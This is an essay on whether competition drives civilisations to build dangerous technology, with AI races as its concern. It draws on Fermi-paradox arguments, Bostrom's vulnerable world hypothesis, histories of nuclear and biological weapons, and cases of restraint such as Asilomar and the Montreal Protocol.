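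The forum post *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* explains why competition might work against survival on any world. Its author supposes that a monster will wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people spend a large but affordable amount on defence. A leader who pays for defence falls behind one who spends the money on growth or weapons, so the author expects the defence to fail. Competition can favour the well prepared if disasters are frequent and mild, as infections are, but not if the first disaster kills everyone.

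The author adds that the post is not about AI, that the theory could easily be wrong, and that resisting the pressure is like sailing against the wind, which is slow and hard but possible. A reader commenting on *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* objects that people adapt, rebuild and coordinate, and that by the same reasoning mosquitoes ought to be easy to wipe out. The monster example also assumes that nobody can make all the competitors pay. A government can do this within a country through taxes, and a company that pays the same tax as its rivals does not fall behind them. No authority can do the same between countries.

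Species from different planets could also compete. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) proposes that the first species to travel between the stars wipes out all the others as it expands, perhaps without noticing, as a construction crew destroys an anthill. The paper compares this to the tragedy of the commons. But the winner survives in this scenario, whereas the worry about AI is that the winner may die with everyone else. Carl Sagan and William Newman, replying to an earlier argument of this kind, had suggested instead that intelligent species would foresee the danger, limit their own growth, and try to destroy any life that did not accept the same limits.

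### A million small risks

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, shows how small risks can add up to something as severe as the Great Filter. Suppose that E actors in a civilisation each control some means of ending it, and that each has a probability P of using it in any given year, whether deliberately or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that the civilisation is still there after y years is

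(1 − P)^(Ey).

If a civilisation has E actors, each with a probability P per year of destroying it, half of all such civilisations are gone after about 0.7/(E × P) years. With a million actors, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year, that is about 700 years. After 56,000 years, only about one civilisation in 10^24 is left.

Sotos, a doctor who worked for the California National Guard, was mainly concerned with biotechnology. His million actors could be hospital staff who engineer viruses to treat cancer. For nuclear weapons, he put E, the number of actors able to end civilisation, at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He would also count any intelligent machines that had the means to do so. In his model, the technology spreads because people want to cure disease, a wish he expects any evolved species to share, and not because anyone is racing. A filter of this kind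 could therefore exist without competition, and an agreement to end a race would not remove it.

Few companies can build frontier AI, but the formula can still show how competition might matter. Suppose five developers each had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Half of the civilisations in this position would be gone in about 14 years. If five more developers joined, and the extra pressure doubled the risk from each to 2%, half would be gone in 3.4 years. Sotos assumes that actors do not influence one another, so his model leaves out the added risk from competitive pressure, which is the main focus of the race models.

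His result over long periods also depends on E and P staying constant, which he admits is unlikely. If the total risk started at one in 1,000 per year, as in his example, but fell by 1% every year, the yearly risks would add up to about 10% over all future time. Roughly 90% of civilisations would then survive indefinitely. A species has to keep reducing the danger from a technology, but it does not have to make the technology perfectly safe at once.

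Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, also replaces the single filter with a long series of tests, including nuclear war and the tragedy of the commons. He suggests that survival may follow Lotka's law, a pattern in scientific publishing in which the number of authors with n papers falls roughly in proportion to 1/n². Under this law, about six species in 100,000 would survive 100 crises. If each crisis were an independent coin toss, only about one in 10^30 would. The slower decline would fit species that get better at surviving with practice, but Peacock takes the pattern from fields such as publishing, golf and business, and has no data on species that faced such crises.

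### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) presents a more careful version of the idea that technology could destroy its inventors. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided a black one through luck rather than wise policy.

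His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Governments cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake.
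- People and states have many different motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The second feature, weak global governance, matters most for a race between states. Two governments may both want to halt a dangerous project, but no higher authority can assure either that the other has halted.

Bostrom illustrates a race with an imaginary version of the Manhattan Project. Suppose its scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders would presumably have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and they might have tested the bomb to stop Germany from getting a monopoly. A united species could have spent the ten years finding out, but for a divided one the bomb could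 be a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom distinguishes this from a disaster caused by bad luck alone, in which everyone would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. AI could also cause this kind of disaster if every developer and government wrongly believed that a new system was safe, and ending the race would not prevent it.

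Bostrom's hypothesis is less extreme than a Great Filter. He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a drop in global economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from either and still settle the galaxy. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, people could prevent the devastation by leaving the semi-anarchic condition.

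Bostrom sees little promise in halting technology in general or changing the range of human motives. Protection against every kind of black ball would require far stronger policing and global governance, including constant surveillance if individuals could cause mass destruction. These powers would carry serious dangers of their own. According to a reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, his case for them is only as strong as his hypothesis is probable. The filter analogy alone therefore doesn't justify a world government. Advocates of one would also have to show that a black ball is likely and that less drastic measures would fail.

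### Would every world fail?

We know of one technological civilisation, our own, and it has not destroyed itself. We cannot infer from one case how many species compete as we do, or how many of those are ruined by competition.

There is some reason to expect competition among alien species too. Peacock notes that organisms on Earth tend to foul their surroundings or outgrow their resources, and he doubts that these habits are peculiar to humans. But *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that cooperation is also central to evolution. The paper argues that an advanced species should have become good at cooperating, so failures of cooperation such as nuclear war should not explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations. It even treats a species' ability to reduce a risk as a reason to think the risk matters little.

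That last step goes too far, because a species may be able to reduce a risk but fail to do so in time. Cooperation within groups can also intensify competition between them. For example, thousands of people work together inside an AI company, which helps make it a strong rival to other companies. Still, in the filter analogy, species reach advanced technology through competition, which leaves out the role of cooperation.

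Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that terms such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" would have a clear meaning for beings very unlike us. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires could not burn there, so its inhabitants might never have seen one. But once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could set the sands alight, and the fire could spread across the planet. The same discovery would be harmless on Earth, so a technology that is fatal to one species need not be fatal to all.

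Nielsen offers the Friendly World Hypothesis as a rival to Bostrom's view. It holds that no technology is at all likely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. Human history so far is compatible with both views.

Even if every species raced to build AI, they would not all have to fail. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals with the same incentives would race on every world, but in a stag hunt, two worlds with the same technology and fears could end differently because the rivals on one of them trusted each other. A stag hunt would stop nearly every species only if rivals also distrusted each other on nearly every world.

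A filter also describes how often civilisations fail across many worlds, whereas the AI race consists of choices made on one. If astronomers learned that 99% of civilisations had destroyed themselves with AI, that would be a good starting estimate for ours, but we would have to adjust it for what we knew about our own companies and governments, which could still change what they do. Nobody has such a figure, so we have no starting estimate.

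The analogy adds a long series of dangers to the game-theoretic argument, which usually covers one race for one prize. An agreement between two labs might get them through the first powerful AI systems and then fail as the technology becomes cheaper and thousands of others can build it. Ronn's point about survivorship bias is also a useful warning to anyone who points out that humanity has survived every technology so far. But the idea of thousands of doomed worlds does not make it harder for rivals on this one to reach an agreement. That depends on their payoffs, what they expect of each other and whether they can detect cheating, and the analogy provides no information about these.

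### Despair or a call to act

The Great Filter does not justify giving up, because we do not know that many civilisations have reached our stage. If life is extremely rare, perhaps none has. If we knew that many had, we would have some reason to think that they saw the danger coming and still failed, and that foresight may not help us either.

Fatalism could still do harm by keeping rivals racing in a stag hunt. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". But his own statement that nobody can substantially slow AI could also be self-fulfilling, because a rival who read it would have reason to expect Anthropic to keep going, and therefore reason to keep going too.

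Other writers use the filter to urge people to act. Michael Garrett ended a 2024 article for The Conversation, about AI and the lack of signals from alien civilisations, by saying that what we do now could decide whether humanity becomes a lasting interstellar civilisation. Ronn argues that humans may be the only form of life able to foresee evolution's traps and change the incentives that lead into them. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori uses "filter" for the obstacles that a plan to survive superintelligence has to pass, beginning with war between nuclear powers. He concludes that countries must remove the competitive pressure first, because trying to solve alignment under that pressure is like swimming against a strong current.

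Nielsen quotes Carl Sagan, who wrote in 1978 that despair over the lack of alien signals was "quite premature". But Nielsen also writes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-hungry people to found what became the leading AI companies. Someone who hears that a technology could give its makers control of the world may decide to build it.

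## Which technologies were built despite known dangers?

The history of nuclear and biological weapons is better evidence about races to build dangerous technology than imaginary worlds are. In four twentieth-century cases, people built weapons they knew were terrible, or built more of them, largely because of what they thought a rival was doing. Historians can now check many of those beliefs against what the rival was actually doing.

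### Szilard's secret

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks apart sets off others. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that this made little impression on his senior colleagues, who thought his reaction would not work, suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and found secrecy alien to science.

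By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus. A chain reaction would be possible if each split, or fission, released more than one neutron. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

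On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who was working on the same question in Paris. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he asked that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. He also promised a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

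Szilard had meanwhile talked Fermi into holding back Columbia's papers. Within weeks he and his friends won promises of support from a rival laboratory in Washington and two leading British physicists, and Niels Bohr agreed to go along. They also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper. They still needed the French, but Joliot cabled in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported similar work. Szilard answered that the report concerned a harmless side effect, but Joliot replied that he would publish.

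In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the official American account, Smyth blamed Joliot's refusal to join a pact to withhold research on a single letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years off. He doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If he kept quiet and others did not, he would lose the credit and perhaps the money for his work on nuclear power. He also did not think that papers passed around four countries could be kept from the Germans.

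Like the less worried lab in the two-lab game, Joliot led his more worried rivals at Columbia to publish too. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper, whose publication Szilard had tried to prevent, prompted physicists in Germany to write to their government and so helped to start the German programme he feared. It also prompted physicists in Britain to write to theirs, and it may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

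A second attempt to keep fission research secret did better. In 1940 Szilard and his colleagues persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. That June, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit asked American journals to send him all papers on fission before printing them. He promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date, so they would not lose credit by waiting. Within weeks he had stopped all sensitive publication in the United States, with no help from the government. But his scheme covered only one country, while the first attempt had needed four and failed when Joliot refused.

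### A race against nobody

After the failure earlier in 1939, Szilard tried to keep Germany from getting a bomb first. That August, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, and their letter helped start the American programme. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, treats the episode as a cautionary tale because Germany was not racing.

The fear of a German bomb had some basis. By the end of April 1939 German scientists had told their army that uranium might make a new kind of explosive, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. By August the army had a research programme, and in October it took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort. According to Belfield, they did so because a bomb would have taken three or four years, the war industries needed the materials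 and workers, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear reaction would not ignite the atmosphere.

Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941, eight months before that decision, so the belief in a German rival was not yet clearly mistaken. It became mistaken while the Americans were building their factories. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports that British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. The British seem to have made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told.

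Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the atomic bomb project to deter Hitler. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and Rotblat left on Christmas Eve. In the *Rotblat Account*, he recalls the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use it.

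According to the CERN Courier, few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, even though everyone knew that Japan lacked the means to build a bomb. Rotblat could not easily have raised the question, because the head of security forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. He had to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected to how the government planned to use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee led by the physicist James Franck, with Szilard as a member, argued in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. The committee expected an arms race to begin by the morning after the first demonstration, and proposed exploding the bomb in front of foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi and J.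 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised the government that they could see no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition, but it did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Franck's committee correctly predicted a nuclear arms race, although nobody can know whether a demonstration of the bomb would have prevented it. Its warning failed partly because it came late. By June 1945 the United States was at war, had spent almost $2 billion on the bomb, and expected a working weapon within weeks.

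The Americans also took the danger to the atmosphere seriously enough to study it. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei and start a reaction that would spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was practically impossible. In a later Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the main reason, which was that air at any temperature would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

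In Bostrom's imaginary version, the scientists find a 1% risk and feel they cannot wait. The real scientists found almost no risk, so nobody knows what they would have done if they had found a higher one. They were right, but they checked their own work in secret, and weapons designers have made large errors. The 1954 Bravo test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because a form of lithium that its designers had thought inert added to the explosion.

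Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. At its peak, the project took 0.4% of American national income, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime, and Soviet spies copied much of the result. He suggests that international control might have had a better chance if the first bomb had come after Stalin's death in 1953. This is speculation, and it depends on no other country starting its own programme.

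### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, in which an atomic bomb would set off nuclear fusion. It would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs.

In October 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. All eight members present advised against it, though they gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. They were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they asked for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield.

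Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They hoped this would set an example, and said that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. In a separate annex, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries would probably detect a test.

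Truman appointed three officials to advise him on the hydrogen bomb and met them for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and he said, "we have no choice." According to an account from Oxford University Press, Truman had already made up his mind and asked what they were waiting for. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he told the public only that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including this one. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

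Truman was right about the Russians, although the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before its first test in August 1953 (Holloway, 1996, *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*). A Soviet group had been working on a design since 1946. Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, dates the Soviet crash programme to June 1948, when Andrei Sakharov and several colleagues joined the work.

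Sakharov, who became the chief designer of the Soviet bomb and later a dissident, said in 1989 that Stalin's circle would have seen American restraint as a trick or as "a manifestation of stupidity or weakness", and would have pressed on either way. This is strong testimony against the hope that the United States could lead by example. It is less relevant to a pledge backed by test detection, under which the Americans would have resumed work as soon as a Soviet test broke it. Sakharov was also guessing at the thoughts of leaders whose meetings he did not attend.

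Each side was partly reacting to the other's work, and the Soviets misread what the Americans were doing. The Soviet crash programme of 1948 followed a report from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for Moscow at Los Alamos. But the American project he described had a low priority, and its design did not work. Soviet physicists stayed with a version of that design until early 1954. Holloway adds that Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 made the Soviet effort more urgent. Bethe had warned in 1952 that publicly intensified American work would "force the Russians even more into developing this weapon".

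In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined how much the United States would have lost by waiting if the Soviet Union had gone ahead regardless. He supposed that the Americans began a crash programme only after August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that relied partly on fusion but was far weaker than the Super.

| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
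|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| American restraint, most probable outcome | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| American restraint, worst plausible outcome | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the United States and the Soviet Union would have built the hydrogen bomb within a few months of each other. York thought this would hardly have mattered, because building a stockpile takes years and the United States had many more atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design. In the most probable case, the Soviet bomb would have come later than it did, because its designers would not have learned from an American test that a much better design existed.

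York and Sakharov can both be right. The Soviet Union would probably have exploited American restraint, but the United States could safely have let it try for a while. In terms of the two-lab game, Truman's advisers greatly overestimated the loss from pausing alone. York had the benefit of hindsight, though. Bundy accepted his technical case but thought no president could have survived politically if a Soviet breakthrough had followed a decision to stay out.

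Bundy complained that Truman never heard of a third choice, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted one. But a ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because the instruments that had detected the Soviet explosion in 1949 could also have detected a hydrogen bomb test. Nobody developed the idea. The committee's members obeyed the rules of secrecy and did not lobby, while Senator Brien McMahon, who supported the bomb, sent the president a 5,000-word brief. Officials had so little information that George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate could begin.

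In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, privately urged the secretary of state to act before the first full test of the hydrogen bomb made the weapon a reality. By then a workable design existed and the programme had strong political support. The test took place that November. Several scientists who had opposed the weapon, including Fermi and Bethe, helped build it.

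### Four missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. A month later the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind. This was the origin of the "missile gap". If the gap was real, a surprise attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to strike back.

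Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on this problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force. As a schoolboy he had written an essay against nuclear weapons. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), which Belfield quotes, he recalls secret estimates from 1958 that the Soviet Union would have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959, and thousands later in the 1960s.

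According to Ellsberg, new intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all unprotected at a single site, while the United States had about forty. A since-declassified intelligence estimate from that September gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, but the United States was ahead on any of these figures. Much the same had happened with bombers a few years earlier, when American intelligence predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and the United States built more than 2,500 of its own. According to Belfield, the Soviet Union built only 93 of the feared model, which could not reach the United States.

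Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg concluded that the Soviet Union had deliberately passed up its one chance to gain the ability to disarm the United States, which was hard to reconcile with a plan for world conquest. He may have given Khrushchev too much credit for restraint, since Khrushchev's first missile was huge, slow to fuel and expensive to base, which gave him good reason to wait for a better one. In either case, Khrushchev was not racing, and his boasts and secrecy hid this.

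The army and navy had doubted the air force's figures, but their dissent had little effect. The government classified the corrected estimate above top secret, and the build-up continued. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles, and contractors, air force commanders and members of Congress all had a stake in them.

Correcting the mistake also had risks. In October 1961 a Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Belfield suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Learning that a rival is weak can calm the stronger side, but announcing it publicly shows the weaker side that its bluff has failed.

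### Biological weapons after the ban

A country can also continue an arms race after its rival has stopped. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had warned American officials that germ weapons would mostly help weaker enemies because they were cheap. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

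Belfield attributes this at least partly to a mistake. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed that they would cheat. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI made things worse by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. A reader commenting on *Are you really in a race?* mentions a similar story about Japan. Before the Second World War, Japanese officers supposedly took Western talk of banning germ warfare as a sign that the West had such weapons.

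However, the false belief that the United States was cheating may not have been the main cause of the Soviet programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent Soviet biochemist, pushed for the programme rather than warning against it, promoting genetic engineering to the leadership as a source of new weapons. Belfield himself notes that the military and industrial organisations that ran it had jobs and budgets to defend. Officials who wanted the weapons anyway would have found it convenient to believe that the Americans were cheating. If they would have gone ahead even with proof that the United States had disarmed, this was a prisoner's dilemma, and better information would not have stopped them.

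The Biological Weapons Convention gave neither side a reliable way to check whether the other was complying. It created no inspectorate, and a country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Instruments abroad can detect a nuclear explosion, but a factory that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

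Without inspections, the Soviet Union could cheat with little fear of exposure, and the United States could not prove that it was honest.

### Belfield's warning to AI researchers

Belfield wrote his essay for people working on AGI. He feared that well-meaning experts would become convinced of an "AGI gap", meaning that a dangerous opponent had at least a 10% chance of building AGI first. They would then call for a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which he put at about $84 billion a year. If the opponent was not racing, they would have rushed a dangerous technology unnecessarily.

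Belfield found the atmosphere at RAND uncomfortably familiar. Ellsberg and his colleagues worked seventy-hour weeks, argued bluntly, and believed that they understood a danger that generals and politicians did not. Ellsberg declined to join the generous pension scheme because he did not expect to live long enough to collect, and Belfield had heard people concerned about AI say the same. The resemblance shows that able and conscientious people can be wrong about the race, but not that those concerned about AI are wrong about the danger, since Ellsberg's fear of nuclear war was reasonable.

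Belfield draws three lessons: experts should make sure that a race exists before joining it, distrust demands for secrecy, and not give up the power they have. A reader objected to the third lesson, arguing that Szilard and his colleagues had used their power very effectively but for a mistaken purpose. Belfield replied that scientists can refuse to campaign for a sprint and can leave one that has lost its purpose. Rotblat left, but he was replaceable and kept quiet about his reasons, and the project went on without him. If many scientists had left at once and said why, the outcome might have been different.

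Another reader thought Belfield was judging with hindsight, because in 1941 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and even a modest chance of a Nazi monopoly might have justified the project. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to begin. He was interested in how valuable better information would have been, and how little it changed when it came.

The bomb's builders reacted differently to the news about Germany partly because they wanted different things. Rotblat would have preferred that nobody have the bomb, and he wanted one only if Hitler might get one. He was in the position of a player in a stag hunt, so the news changed his decision. Groves wanted the bomb as an advantage over the Soviet Union, so the same news gave him no reason to stop. Checking whether a rival is racing can therefore end a race only if the people in charge would rather not race.

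Unlike the Americans of 1944, AI developers are plainly competing, since they sell their models and publish test results. They could more easily be wrong about what they cannot see, such as a rival's unreleased models, a government's secret project, or how willing the others are to stop. If Stuart Russell is right that the leading chief executives want to disarm, but they do not believe this of each other, their position is closer to Ellsberg's than it looks.

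Belfield's cases cannot show how often this happens. When a reader pointed out that he had picked two that fitted his argument, he agreed and said he had meant them as a warning, not as evidence of what is typical. There are also counterexamples. Some American estimates gave the Soviet Union a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. The race for the hydrogen bomb was real by the time Truman asked about it. A later article on mistaken sprints in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) accepted that not all sprints are mistaken, and recommended gathering intelligence vigorously and assessing it soberly.

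The four cases here are a biased sample, because they are famous for weapons that were built, and a technology that people quietly gave up leaves less of a record. All four were state weapons programmes, begun during a world war or the Cold War by governments that could fund them and silence their critics. AI companies have to raise money from investors, and their employees can resign in public, as Jacob Coxon did. The danger also differs. Apart from the brief worry about the atmosphere, the builders of nuclear weapons mainly feared what an enemy would do with them, and having the same weapon offered some protection. If the danger is that developers will lose control of their own AI, building one to match a rival's offers no such protection.

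## When have dangerous technologies been held back?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that restraint in developing technology is common. A history of famous weapons can miss this restraint, because technologies that people gave up are easy to forget. She lists valuable technologies that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and a great deal of medical research. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

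Grace's list mixes technologies people stopped with others they only slowed, such as nuclear power. She also chose examples of restraint, so her list cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Individual cases are more useful because they show what made people hold back and what they gave up.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her teacher Robert Pollack feared that the bacteria might spread cancer, and he urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz dropped it. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he agreed to wait because he could not rule it out.

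Their restraint did not delay the field for long. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and another of Berg's students had helped them clone animal DNA in it. Scientists could now easily make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the danger. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

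The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They voted overwhelmingly to resume work under strict rules, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on their advice in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment to one of four containment levels, the lowest requiring ordinary good laboratory practice and the highest requiring airlocks and exit showers. For some experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules.

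In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) examined why scientists cooperated. The field was small, companies had hardly entered it, and prominent scientists led the effort. Many participants hoped to avoid regulation by outsiders, and a law professor alarmed them on the last night by explaining the damages they might owe if their work hurt someone. Berg's group also kept its list of suspended experiments short, partly so that others would accept it.

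The rules soon came under commercial pressure. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that a university team in San Francisco broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. Companies seem to have followed the guidelines more closely, although the NIH could not compel them to. Grace thinks this was because they had good reasons to comply and more money to spend on safety.

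Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most of the work was by then unregulated. Because the feared dangers never appeared, nobody knows whether the scientists would have kept the pause going if the danger had been real. Grace found reasons to doubt that they would have. Several of those involved noticed that researchers tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, said he would probably have explained his worries away if his own work had been at stake.

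### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet light. Some consumers boycotted spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 scientists reported a startling loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They did so even though, according to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance*, American industries worth more than $350 billion in today's money depended on such chemicals.

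The treaty at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs, but governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an environmental group, calls this pattern "start and strengthen". Our World in Data reports that the world's consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals had fallen from its 1986 level by more than 60% by 1995, 80% by 2000 and 99.7% by 2018. If countries continue to comply, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*.

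Several things made this easier. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that people could understand the risk of skin cancer, scientists agreed on the cause, and manufacturers could make reasonable substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and later sold the replacements. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has cited official estimates that the cuts would cost the United States roughly $20 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if no other country joined. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma.

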